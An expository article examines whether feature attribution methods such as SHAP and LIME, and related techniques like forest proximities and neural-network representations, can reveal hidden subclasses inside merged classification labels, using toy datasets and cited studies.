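# Whether feature attribution methods reveal hidden subclasses inside merged classification labels

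## Merged labels, hidden subclasses and feature attributions

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that sorts examples into categories. People label a set of examples with the right categories, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers mostly match the labels. A single label often covers several distinct kinds of example. Kage and Andreadis (2021), in *Class Introspection*, imagine a classifier that tells pictures of apples from pictures of oranges. Oranges are all roughly orange, while apples can be red, green or yellow. If every apple is labelled just "apple", its colour is recorded only in the picture.

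"Apple" is a merged class, a single training label covering two or more groups that could have had their own labels. Each group is a hidden subclass. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) formalize this in *No Subclass Left Behind*. Every example has features x, a visible label y and an unobserved subclass label z. Here z determines y, since every green apple is an apple, but y does not determine z. Training uses only x and y.

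Feature attribution methods are one possible way to recover the groups. For each prediction, they give every input feature a score for how much it raised or lowered the prediction. If a classifier relies on different features for red apples and green ones, their scores may differ, and grouping the apples by their scores may reveal a distinction that the labels left out.

### Why labels get merged

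Subclasses are most often merged because labelling them separately takes too much work. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, point out that a "lung cancer" label covers solid and subsolid tumours, in central and peripheral positions, and that labelling every such subset of a medical dataset can be slow or practically impossible. MURA, a public collection of bone and joint x-rays, has only the labels "normal" and "abnormal". A radiologist who reviewed the "abnormal" images distinguished fractures, metal hardware and degenerative joint disease, which differ considerably in appearance and in importance to the patient.

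Other labels, such as asthma, are coarse by convention. *Conceptualization of Heterogeneity of Chronic Diseases and Atherosclerosis* describes "asthma" as a historical umbrella term for several different disease processes. Doctors now commonly divide asthma patients by the kind of inflammation in their airways. According to the review *Mechanisms and therapeutic strategies of asthma*, patients with "type 2" inflammation often respond well to corticosteroids, while those without it tend to respond poorly. A label that merges the two groups therefore hides information a doctor would want when choosing a treatment.

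Sometimes nobody yet knows the difference between the subclasses. People writing a list of labels can include only the subclasses they have thought of. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues add that new treatments and previously unseen diseases can make a good list obsolete.

Merging can also happen by accident, when someone combines datasets. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Arbor*, give the example of one dataset that labels container ships "container ship" and another that labels both container ships and bulk carriers "cargo ship". No image in the combined data is labelled "bulk carrier". Other merging is a choice about how to define the task. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) uses photographs of dogs, cats, cars and trucks to compare two ways of learning to separate animals from vehicles: training on the two broad labels, or training on the four narrow ones and adding up the probabilities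 afterwards. Its evidence favours the narrow labels, even though the task only requires the broad ones.

The reason for merging subclasses under one label affects how well anyone can check a claim to have separated them. If labeling them separately was too expensive, an expert can label a few hundred examples for comparison, but if the subclasses are unknown, there are no correct labels to compare against. Most experiments therefore merge classes that already have separate labels and use the original labels to check the result.

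### Trees, ensembles and neural networks

A decision tree classifies an example using the answers to a series of questions. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses a tree with two questions, whether the patient has a fever and whether the patient has a cough. The tree gives a disease risk of 80 if both answers are yes and about 0 otherwise. Training builds a tree from the top, choosing at each step the question that best separates the training examples by label. The path from the first question to the output shows why the tree gave that output.

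Single trees are usually not very accurate, so practitioners combine many into a tree ensemble. In a random forest, each tree trains on a different random sample of the examples and considers a random selection of features at each question. The forest then averages the trees' answers. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. *XGBoost* (2016) introduced a widely used program for gradient boosting and reported that every top-ten team in the 2015 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition, used it.

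A neural network passes the features through layers of small units instead of a series of questions. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function, and training adjusts the weights. A person can't read a decision path off a network with a hundred thousand weights or an ensemble of a thousand trees, so attributions are used to help explain their predictions.

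### Feature attributions: SHAP and LIME

Each feature attribution applies to a single prediction. The attributions for one example form its attribution vector, which *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) defines as having one entry for each feature the model uses. An example with 164 features therefore has a vector of 164 numbers.

Most work on hidden subclasses uses SHAP, a family of attribution methods. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) starts from a base value, the model's average prediction when no feature values are known, and divides the difference between that value and the actual prediction among the features. The division rule comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it to share a total among players who had earned it jointly.

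Suppose that all four combinations of answers in the fever-and-cough tree are equally common. The average risk is then 20, and a patient with both symptoms gets 80, so there are 60 points to divide between the symptoms. If we learn about the fever first, the expected risk rises from 20 to 40, and learning about the cough raises it to 80. In the opposite order, the cough adds 20 points and the fever adds 40. SHAP averages over the two orders and gives each symptom 30 points. When Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people how they would divide the 60 points, the most common answer was an equal split.

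The words "knows none of the features" raise a difficulty, because most models cannot run with an input missing. SHAP programs therefore fill the gap with values from a set of reference examples, called the background data. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, stress that every method that splits a prediction into a sum of contributions needs a point of comparison, such as an all-zero input, the average example or a sample of the training data. An attribution of +30 for fever means 30 points more than some reference, so the number may change if a different reference is used, even for the same model and patient.

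LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains a prediction by fitting a simple model that imitates the classifier only near one example. It makes many slightly altered copies of the example, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients serve as the attributions. Because the copies are a random sample, the attributions are partly random too, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty the procedure introduces.

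Attribution methods often explain the same prediction differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ordering of features. They also distinguish attribution from causation. A large attribution for fever means that the model's output depends on fever, not that fever causes the disease or that lowering it would help.

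### Clustering by attributions

Clustering sorts examples into groups by similarity, without using labels. Kage and Andreadis use DBSCAN, which, unlike algorithms such as k-means, does not require the user to set the number of groups in advance. It starts from an example, gathers everything within a chosen distance, keeps the collection as a cluster if it is large enough, and marks isolated examples as noise. The user still has to choose the distance, and a poor choice can put everything in one cluster or mark most of the data as noise.

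Schulz, Chapman-Rounds and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring disease subtypes from clusters in explanation space*, observe that the most obvious groups in a set of brain scans may reflect sex or age rather than the disease under study. Their remedy, attribution clustering, is to train a classifier to tell healthy people from patients and then cluster the patients by attribution vector. A feature that the classifier ignores should get an attribution near zero, however much it varies from person to person, and so should have little effect on the clusters. Lundberg and colleagues had earlier called this method "supervised clustering", because the labels influence the attributions through the trained model.

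Kage and Andreadis's version classifies every example, computes an attribution vector for each, and clusters the vectors separately within each predicted class. Two or more large clusters within a class may indicate a hidden subclass, which a person then examines. When the true groups are known, researchers often score the clusters by adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is about 0 when clusters and groups agree no better than chance and 1 when they match perfectly.

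### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A claim that attributions "revealed" a hidden subclass conflates three questions, about the data, the model and the attributions. Answering yes to one does not answer the others.

It can be very hard to tell whether data on a disease contain subclasses. In *Features of asthma which provide meaningful insights for understanding the disease heterogeneity*, Deliu, Yavuz and colleagues (2017) clustered 613 children with asthma, once on 45 clinical variables and once on a compressed version of the same variables. Both runs gave five clusters, but the two sets overlapped little, and most clusters were unstable when the researchers resampled the children. Clinicians then picked out four features that had distinguished the clusters in both runs (age of onset, allergic sensitisation, severity and recent attacks). Clustering on those four alone gave five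 very stable groups, but these divided the children differently from either earlier run. The stability shows that the grouping is repeatable given those four features, but leaves open whether the groups are five different diseases.

Real subclasses may also not differ in the measured features. Sohoni and colleagues note that if two subclasses have the same distribution of features, nothing computed from the features can separate them. Red and green apples of the same variety might be almost indistinguishable in black-and-white photographs.

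**Does the model treat the subclasses differently?** A classifier may be less accurate on one subclass than on another, a problem known as hidden stratification, or it may reach the same answer for both using different features. It may also do neither. Kage and Andreadis recovered merged pairs of handwritten digits, but they warn that a model can treat a merged class as a catch-all, especially when there are few other classes to learn. For example, a model that sorts only apples and oranges could learn to recognise the colour orange and call everything else an apple. It would not need the difference between red and green apples, even though that difference is obvious in the pictures.

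An attribution vector reduces the model's behaviour on an example to one number per feature, so two different routes to the same prediction could in principle produce similar vectors. In two studies of simulated data, however, the attributions separated subgroups within a class. *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025) describes three classes whose SHAP vectors formed four clusters, because one class split into examples with a positive value for one feature and a negative value for another, and examples with the signs reversed. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) found two subgroups within one class with all three classifiers it compared, most clearly with the neural network. These results show that such a split is possible, but they are little evidence of how often one would appear in real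 data.

### Three small datasets

Three invented datasets, Layouts 1, 2 and 3, are small enough to work through by hand. Each has two yes/no features, x1 and x2, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each of the four possible combinations, or cells, holds a quarter of the examples. The merged class consists of two hidden subclasses, A and B, and all remaining examples belong to one other class. The only training labels are "merged" and "other".

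- **Layout 1:** the merged class is x1 = 1. Subclass A has x2 = 1 and subclass B has x2 = 0.
- **Layout 2:** the merged class is "x1 = 1 or x2 = 1", including examples where both are 1. Subclass A has x1 = 1, and subclass B is the cell (0,1).
- **Layout 3:** the merged class is "exactly one feature is 1". Subclass A is the cell (1,0) and subclass B is the cell (0,1).

| Cell (x1, x2) | Share of examples | Layout 1 | Layout 2 | Layout 3 |
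|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1/4 | other | other | other |
| (0,1) | 1/4 | other | merged, B | merged, B |
| (1,0) | 1/4 | merged, B | merged, A | merged, A |
| (1,1) | 1/4 | merged, A | merged, A | other |

Equal frequencies make the two features independent, so knowing x1 doesn't help predict x2. SHAP programs can fill in an absent feature from all the background examples or only from those that match the known features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two choices generally give different attributions when features are correlated. When features are independent, as they are here, both choices give the same attributions.

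## What tree ensembles and neural networks learn from a merged label

Training on the labels "merged" and "other" does not penalize a classifier for confusing subclass A with subclass B. The classifier may still separate the two, because doing so can help it distinguish "merged" from "other". Whether it does depends mostly on where the subclasses lie relative to the "other" class, which is how Layouts 1, 2 and 3 differ.

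### How a tree picks its questions

Many programs that build classification trees score a question by how much it lowers the Gini impurity of the examples. Gini impurity is the probability that two examples drawn at random from a group, with the first put back before the second draw, have different labels. If a share p1 of the group has one label, p2 another and so on, the impurity is

1 − (p1² + p2² + …)

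A group with a single label has impurity 0, and a group divided evenly between two labels has impurity 0.5. Each question splits a group in two, and its gain is the impurity of the original group minus the average impurity of the two new ones, weighted by their sizes. The program picks the question with the largest gain, splits the examples, and repeats this inside each new group until the group has only one label or meets another stopping rule, such as a maximum depth. The final groups are the leaves of the tree. The procedure is greedy because it compares only the gains of the current split, without checking whether a question with a low gain now would make a question with a high gain possible later.

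In Layout 1, half of the examples are merged and half are other, so the impurity at the root (before any split) is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. Splitting on x1 completely separates the merged examples from the other examples. Both sides then have impurity 0, so the gain is 0.5. Splitting on x2 leaves each side half merged and half other, so the gain is 0. The tree therefore splits on x1 and stops, with A and B together in one leaf.

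Giving A and B separate labels, with the same examples and features, changes this. The root impurity becomes 1 − (0.0625 + 0.0625 + 0.25) = 0.625. The best first split is still on x1, with a gain of 0.375 against 0.125 for x2, but the group with x1 = 1 is now labeled half A and half B. Splitting that group on x2 gains 0.5 and puts A and B in separate leaves.

Layout 2 has three merged cells out of four, so its root impurity is 1 − (0.5625 + 0.0625) = 0.375. Splitting on x1 gives one pure group and one evenly divided group, with an average impurity of 0.25 and a gain of 0.125. By symmetry, splitting on x2 has the same gain, so the resulting tree depends on how the program breaks the tie. If it splits on x1 first, the group with x1 = 1 becomes a leaf containing all of A, and a second split on x2 (gain 0.5) gives B its own leaf. This tree separates the hidden subclasses exactly, even though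 it was trained only on merged labels. If the program splits on x2 first, one leaf contains all of B and the half of A that has both features, while the rest of A ends up in another leaf. Both trees classify every example correctly, and the merged labels provide no basis for preferring the one that matches the subclasses.

In Layout 3, the "exclusive or" (XOR) pattern, a split on either feature leaves both sides half merged and half other. Neither split produces any gain at the root, although the two features together determine the label. A program that requires a positive gain stops immediately and gets half of the examples wrong. A program that splits regardless finds a gain of 0.5 in each group at the next level, classifies every example correctly, and puts A and B in different leaves.

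The shape of the leaves explains all three results. Each question splits on a single feature, so every leaf is a box with one range of values per feature. Any box that contains both (1,0) and (0,1) contains all four cells. In Layouts 2 and 3, that includes at least one cell of the other class, so an error-free tree has to separate (1,0) from (0,1). In Layout 1, the box x1 = 1 contains only A and B, so the tree can leave them together. In general, an error-free tree has to separate two subclasses if every box containing both also contains examples of another class. The size of the difference between the subclasses doesn't matter, so A and B could differ in fifty features and still share a leaf.

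### What forests and boosting change

A random forest trains each tree on a bootstrap sample, which has as many examples as the dataset but is drawn at random with replacement. Some examples appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all, so the cells are no longer exactly equal in size, which breaks the ties. For example, if a sample of 100 examples from Layout 3 contains 28 from cell (0,0), 22 from (0,1), and 25 from each of the other two, the gain from x1 at the root is about 0.002 and the gain from x2 is almost exactly 0. The tree splits on x1, and then x2 gains nearly 0.5 in each group. But an irrelevant third feature could easily show a gain of 0.002 by chance. In a dataset with many features, a tree may make several useless splits before it splits on x1 and x2.

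Forests also restrict each split to a random selection of features, which can separate subclasses even when this doesn't help classification. If only one randomly chosen feature is available at the root in Layout 1, about half of the trees have to start with x2, which gains nothing. If the program splits on it anyway, both resulting groups still need a split on x1, and A and B end up in different leaves. This separation is a by-product of the random feature selection, and a column of coin flips in place of x2 would have divided the merged class in the same way.

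Gradient boosting usually uses shallower trees, each of which fits the errors the earlier ones left. Layout 2 is small enough to work through by hand. Here, merged examples have the target 1, other examples have the target 0, the loss is squared error, and each tree has only one split. The starting prediction is the average target, 0.75.

| Cell (x1, x2) | Target | Start | After a tree on x1 | After a tree on x2 |
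|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| (0,1), subclass B | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| (1,0), subclass A | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| (1,1), subclass A | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, two trees are enough to classify every cell correctly. Cells (1,0) and (0,1) get the same score, but x1 raised the score of one and x2 raised the score of the other. Attributions may show this difference. The remaining errors are 0.25 each and follow the XOR pattern, so more single-split trees cannot reduce them.

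Tree depth therefore limits what boosting can learn. A sum of trees with one split each gives a score of the form g1(x1) + g2(x2), so the scores of cells (1,0) and (0,1) add up to the same total as those of (0,0) and (1,1). In Layout 3, both merged cells would have to score above the cut-off and the other two below it, which is impossible if the totals are equal. Boosting needs trees with at least two levels of splits here, however many trees it adds. In Layout 1, the first tree splits on x1, and any remaining error is the same for A and B, so splitting on x2 never reduces it. Boosting that considers every feature at every split avoids the accidental separations that occur in a forest.

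### Forest proximity

A forest's internal splits leave a record that anyone can read without an attribution method. *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (2024) gives the original definition of forest proximity:

proximity(i, j) = (trees in which i and j share a leaf) / (all trees)

A clustering program can group the examples using one minus the proximity as the distance. *Revisiting Forest Proximities via Sparse Leaf-Incidence Kernels* (2026) points out that proximities of this kind emphasise structure relevant to the prediction task over the geometry of the raw features. They also have a simple algebraic form. Each example becomes a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for every leaf in the forest and a 1 for each leaf the example lands in. Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the number of leaves the two examples share.

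We can calculate the proximities for the layouts exactly. The values in the table are for a program that breaks ties at random, splits even when the gain is 0, and continues until every leaf is pure. They don't account for chance variation between bootstrap samples.

| Layout | Root impurity | Gain from x1 | Gain from x2 | Average A–B proximity, both features available | Average A–B proximity, one random feature at the root |
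|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average for Layout 2 hides the fact that examples in (1,0) and (0,1) never share a leaf, while examples in (1,1) share one with each of those cells in half of the trees. Clustering these proximities would show three groups, with (1,1) in the middle. With only two clusters, the algorithm would have to assign (1,1) to one side arbitrarily, and it would match the true subclasses only half of the time. In Layout 1 with one random feature, clustering would separate A from B quite cleanly, although the difference between them is unrelated to the label.

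Rhodes, Cutler and Moon (2022), in *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities*, argue that existing definitions of proximity also misrepresent the geometry a forest learned. The original definition, for example, counts a shared leaf equally whether it holds two examples or a thousand. Their alternative, RF-GAP, uses only the trees that did not train on example i. In each of those trees, it divides a fixed amount of weight among the training examples in i's leaf, and then it averages over the trees. They prove that a vote among the training examples with these weights exactly matches the prediction those same trees make for i. This ties the similarity to the predictions, but accidental splits still affect it. In Layout 1 with one random feature, an example from A would give about three quarters of its weight to A and one quarter to B.

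*Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues, 2025) clusters the trees instead of the examples, by comparing the trees' rules and predictions. A Layout 2 forest contains two families of trees, those that start with x1 and those that start with x2. The two families make identical predictions from different rules, and only one of them separates A from B.

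### Small disjuncts and class decomposition

Researchers noticed long before SHAP that classifiers break classes into pieces. Each path through a decision tree is a list of conditions joined by "and", and a class is the set of paths that lead to it, joined by "or". Each path in that set is called a disjunct, the logical term for a part of an "or" statement. *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts* (Holte, Acker and Porter, 1989) drew attention to disjuncts that correctly classify only a few training examples each. These small disjuncts have much higher error rates than large ones, but removing them all lowers accuracy because together they can cover a sizeable share of the data.

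The errors can be extremely concentrated in the smallest disjuncts. The research summary *Small Disjuncts* cites a 2000 result by Weiss and Hirsh for the tree-building program C4.5 on a dataset of congressional votes. The smallest disjuncts, which covered 20% of the correctly classified test examples, covered more than 90% of the errors. If a classifier with these figures got 950 of 1,000 test examples right, its smallest disjuncts would contain 190 correct answers and at least 45 errors, an error rate of at least 19%. The rest would contain 760 correct answers and at most 5 errors, a rate below 1%.

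A small disjunct, a leaf that covers few training examples, may represent a real but rare subclass, and later studies found that small disjuncts often correspond to rare cases. But the leaf may also hold a few mislabelled examples that the tree fitted one by one, so a small leaf alone can't establish that there is a subclass. Classifiers also tend to do worst on rare subclasses.

Two papers from 2003 proposed finding the subclasses within each class before training. In *A Decomposition of Classes via Clustering to Explain and Improve Naive Bayes*, Vilalta and Rish (2003) clustered the examples of each class separately, treated each cluster as its own class, and trained a classifier on the new labels. On 26 real datasets, this significantly improved naive Bayes, a simple classifier that assumes features are independent within each class. The improvement was largest on datasets whose classes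 had many clusters on average.

Layout 3 shows why splitting the merged class can work. In both the merged class and the other class, x1 equals 1 half of the time, and so does x2. Naive Bayes uses only these separate frequencies, so it gives both classes probability 0.5 in every cell. Splitting the merged class produces A, which always has x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and B, which always has the reverse. For an example in cell (1,0), naive Bayes multiplies the share of each class by the frequencies of the two feature values. It gets 0.25 × 1 × 1 = 0.25 for A, 0 for B, and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 for "other", so it correctly chooses A. In cells (0,0) and (1,1), A and B both get 0, so it chooses "other".

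Naive Bayes benefits from class decomposition because it is too simple to represent the merged class as a whole. *Class decomposition via clustering* (Vilalta, Achari and Eick, 2003) therefore recommends the method for inflexible classifiers, such as linear ones. *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2019) describes a later comparison by Fradkin that fits this explanation. Narrower labels helped a linear support vector machine (a classifier that draws the boundary with the widest margin), because several straight boundaries together can approximate a curved one, but they did not help a version that could already draw curved boundaries. A flexible model can handle a class made up of several groups without a separate label for each. Class decomposition also reveals little about what a given model has learned, since its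 clusters come from the features alone.

### Neural collapse and what survives it

The nearest equivalent to a tree's leaves in a neural network is the last-layer representation, the list of numbers the network computes for an example just before the final step. In ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, the list has 512 numbers. The final step computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each class and predicts the class with the largest sum.

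Late in training, these representations settle into a simple pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho named neural collapse in 2020. *Fine-Grained Generalization via Structuralizing Concept and Feature Space* (2026) summarises its four parts. The representations of all training examples in a class converge towards the class mean. The class means move to the corners of a regular simplex centred on the overall mean (an equilateral triangle for three classes, a regular tetrahedron for four). The weights of the final step line up with the class means, apart from scale. Classification then amounts to choosing the class with the nearest mean.

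If neural collapse were complete, all examples with the same merged label would have the same representation, so clustering the representations could not recover the hidden subclasses A and B. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes in pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. Then they trained ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until it made no errors on the training images.

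By the usual measures, the representations collapsed into five clusters, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. To find out how much information survived, Yang and colleagues reduced the representations of each merged class to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together, and divided them into two groups with k-means. They then trained a linear classifier on the full 512-number representations, using these groups as labels. On the ordinary ten-class test set, this classifier was more than 93% accurate, about as good as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. An arbitrary division of each pair would have scored about 50%.

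The procedure had the advantage of using the true number of subclasses, two per merged class, which nobody would know for a real merged label. Yang and colleagues also had to match the unnamed groups to the original classes, and reported the best matching, but with only two groups per merged class this can't explain a score of 93%. The test with new images is a useful check on t-SNE, which can make clusters look more distinct than they are.

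A class can collapse and still contain two clusters, because the standard measure of collapse compares the spread within classes to the spread between them. Suppose the means of two broad classes are 100 units apart, the centres of subclasses A and B within one of them are 1 unit apart, and examples scatter by about 0.1 around their own subclass centre. The variance within the merged class is about 0.26 and the variance between the classes is 2,500, a ratio of roughly 1 to 10,000. The merged class is almost a point on the scale of the whole dataset. But the distance between the centres of A and B is ten times the scatter around each, so the two are easy to separate when we look at the merged class alone.

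There is also little pressure during training to remove the remaining difference. With five labels, the final step computes five weighted sums of 512 numbers, so a representation can move in at least 507 independent directions without changing any of the sums. A difference between airplanes and dogs along those directions does not increase prediction error. Other pressures in training, such as the penalty on large weights that most training procedures include, could still shrink it. The subclusters were nevertheless visible after 1,000 passes through the data, and Yang and colleagues found that their strength varied with the size of the weight penalty and the learning rate.

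During training, the ten original classes appeared in the representations first and collapsed into five later. When Yang and colleagues split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two labels, giving twenty, the representations also moved first towards ten clusters, and traces of those ten remained at the end. An early version of a network might therefore show hidden subclasses more clearly than the finished one.

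Sohoni and colleagues had already observed that subclasses often form separate clusters in a network's last layer. The network's accuracy differed widely between the subclasses they studied, and they attributed the clusters to that difference. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the clusters appeared without such a difference, so a network can perform well on both subclasses and still represent them differently.

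But pairs such as airplane and dog are an easy case. CIFAR-100, a related collection, officially groups its 100 classes into 20 broad categories of five. When Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on those 20 labels, the subclasses separated only partly. Crabs were mixed with lobsters, and in one vehicle category, bicycles were mixed with motorcycles but stood apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. The subclasses separated much better when the 100 classes were grouped at random. Most merged labels in real use resemble the official categories, because people put similar things under one name. The subclusters also depended on network design, appearing in ResNet and DenseNet but not in the older VGG.

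*Hypernym Bias* (2025) extends measurements of collapse in the opposite direction, to categories broader than the network's training labels. The labels are the 1,000 narrow classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and the broader categories are the groups above those classes in a dictionary of word meanings.

### Common features and rare ones

Two theoretical results help to explain why random pairs separate and natural categories separate less. Yang and colleagues analysed a small network trained on four clusters of points, with one label for the first two clusters and another for the last two. The cluster centres are at right angles to each other, so two clusters with the same label have no feature in common. They prove that, under certain conditions on the amount of data, the noise and the starting weights, the trained network represents two points from one cluster much closer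 together than two points from different clusters with the same label. This happens even though a single unit could in principle respond equally to both clusters. The main step in the proof is to show that the units come to respond more to the cluster centres than to the noise in individual examples.

In *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) model each image as a set of patches. Some patches contain a feature that every member of the broad class shares, others contain a feature specific to the subclass, and the rest are noise. In their example, ear shape separates most cats from most dogs, while details of the fur distinguish breeds. They prove that a network trained on the broad labels learns only the common features well. It makes few errors on ordinary images but still fails on a substantial share of hard ones, such as a close-up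 of fur with no ears in view. A network trained on the subclass labels learns both kinds of feature and does well on both kinds of image.

The proof covers an extreme case, with two-layer networks, uncorrelated features and no hard images in training, but the reason behind it plausibly applies more widely. If there are ten breeds of cat, the feature they share appears in every cat picture and each breed's own feature in about a tenth of them, so the network learns the shared feature faster. Once that feature has brought the training error close to zero, little error remains for the network to learn anything else from.

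The two theorems are consistent because they make different assumptions about the data. Airplanes and dogs share almost no features that distinguish them from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, so the network has to learn something about each. Bicycles and motorcycles share two wheels and a frame, so a network can recognize the merged class without telling them apart. In Layout 1, the simplest case of a shared feature, x1 = 1 identifies the whole merged class, so the tree does not separate the subclasses either.

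### How much narrower labels add

Comparing networks trained on merged and narrower labels for the same task gives some idea of how much a network fails to learn without the information that merging removes. Chen and colleagues trained image networks on the same photographs, once with broad labels and once with narrow ones, and kept everything else the same except the number of outputs. They then converted the narrow predictions to broad ones and scored both networks on the broad task.

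| Task | Broad labels | Narrow labels | Test accuracy, broad training | Test accuracy, narrow training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, animal or vehicle | 2 | 10 | 98.42% | 99.20% |
| CIFAR-100, all categories | 20 | 100 | 85.04% | 85.05% |
| CIFAR-100, animal categories | 10 | 50 | 81.42% | 83.44% |
| ImageNet, dog or cat | 2 | 10 | 92.68% | 94.67% |
| ImageNet, fruit or vegetable | 2 | 17 | 89.65% | 93.15% |

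The 0.78-point gain on the animal-or-vehicle task cuts errors roughly in half, from 1.58% to 0.80%. On that task and the two ImageNet tasks, a network trained on 40% of the images with narrow labels did better than one trained on all of them with broad labels. So although networks trained on merged labels may retain much subclass information, they evidently fail to learn some useful features.

The full CIFAR-100 task is the exception, with a gain of 0.01 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that narrow labels add less when there are already many broad ones. Yang and colleagues found bicycles mixed with motorcycles in the same 20 categories that this task uses. The two groups used different networks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a network can leave subclasses mixed together with almost no loss of accuracy on the broad task.

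The level of detail in labels also affects what a network learns for later tasks. Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, pretrained a network on ImageNet-21k using labels of varying detail, then adapted it to the standard 1,000-class ImageNet task. Final accuracy was 82.51% with 21,843 pretraining labels, 80.26% with 2,281, and 72.75% with 38. Training on the 1,000-class data alone gave 77.91%, so pretraining with 38 labels was worse than no pretraining, even though it used about ten times as many images.

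More labels did not always help, though. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with 11 broad categories, the error fell and then rose as the labels from the biological hierarchy became narrower. Random labels gave the worst results. Labels from clustering worked better when Hong and colleagues clustered each broad category separately instead of the whole dataset at once. To help, the extra labels have to follow real differences that are relevant to the broad task.

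*The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, in its version of July 2026, goes further and finds that narrow labels can do harm. Part of the explanation lies in an exact relation between the two kinds of training. Networks usually learn by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct label, and for narrow labels that loss splits into two parts:

narrow-label loss = broad-label loss + loss from confusing subclasses within a class

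Suppose a network sees a picture of a cat and assigns probability 0.6 to cat and 0.3 to dog, so 0.9 to animal. The broad-label loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. The loss from confusing subclasses is −ln(0.6/0.9), or about 0.41, and the two add up to −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. Training on the broad label minimises only the first part, which would be the same if the network assigned 0.3 to cat and 0.6 to dog.

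Whether the second part helps depends on how much the boundaries between subclasses overlap with those needed for the broad task. The paper calls a lack of overlap "boundary redundancy". Wheels and paws are enough to separate animals from vehicles, so the boundary between cats and dogs is redundant for that task. Separating cats and trucks from dogs and cars does require the boundary between cats and dogs. In experiments with small networks of 30 hidden units, narrow labels never improved on broad ones for the animals-and-vehicles task, but consistently did for the task that mixed them. For tasks between these extremes, narrow labels helped when training data was scarce relative to the number of weights, and hurt when it was plentiful.

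The researchers used an artificial dataset to control redundancy exactly. They placed points on eight concentric circles and alternated two broad labels across them. When each circle was its own subclass, the broad and narrow tasks had the same boundaries, and training on narrow labels was never worse than training on broad ones. As the researchers mixed the subclasses across circles of the same broad class, the advantage of narrow labels shrank, and with enough data it remained only where redundancy was low. The alternating circles are a more complex version of Layout 3, with examples of the other class between the pieces of a merged class.

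The finding for animals and vehicles seems to conflict with the gain Chen and colleagues measured on the same kind of task. Their network had 11.1 million weights for 50,000 images, far more than the small networks had. Larger convolutional networks in the 2026 version also benefited more when redundancy was low, but AlexNet, the largest of them, did not follow the small networks' trend as the ratio of weights to data increased. The paper leaves open how very large networks behave.

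A network has less need to distinguish subclasses when the boundary between them is redundant, so it would be useful to measure redundancy before looking for subclasses. The researchers found no general way to do this, but they report two rough substitutes, the accuracy of a linear classifier on the broad task and a score for how compact the broad classes are. When they grouped eight kinds of clothing in different ways, higher values on either measure went with a smaller benefit from narrow labels. However, high linear accuracy does not rule out subclasses that attributions could reveal. In Layout 2, a straight line perfectly separates the merged class from the other class, yet examples in (1,0) get their label because of x1 and examples in (0,1) because of x2.

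## Why overall accuracy can miss a hidden subclass

People usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test examples it gets right. For a merged class, this is an average of the accuracies on the hidden subclasses, weighted by their sizes:

class accuracy = share of A × accuracy on A + share of B × accuracy on B + …

Suppose subclass A makes up 95% of a class and the classifier is 98% accurate on it, while subclass B makes up 5% and the classifier is 60% accurate on it. Accuracy on the whole class is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.961, or 96.1%, which is only 1.9 points below the accuracy on A. But in a test set with 1,000 examples of the class, the 50 examples of B account for 20 of the 39 errors.

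The average alone is a poor guide to how low the accuracy on B could be. If all 39 errors fell on B, the classifier would get only 11 of B's 50 examples right, or 22%, and the class accuracy would still be 96.1%. If B had only 10 examples, the classifier could get every one wrong.

In this example, the classifier fails on B, but the average doesn't show it. Anyone with subclass labels could find the failure by measuring accuracy on A and B separately. A classifier can also be accurate on every subclass but use different features for each, as in cells (1,0) and (0,1) of Layout 2. If its accuracy is 100% in both cells, measuring accuracy by subclass won't show this difference, even with perfect subclass labels. Most research on hidden subclasses deals with failures, and its methods often depend on there being a failure to find.

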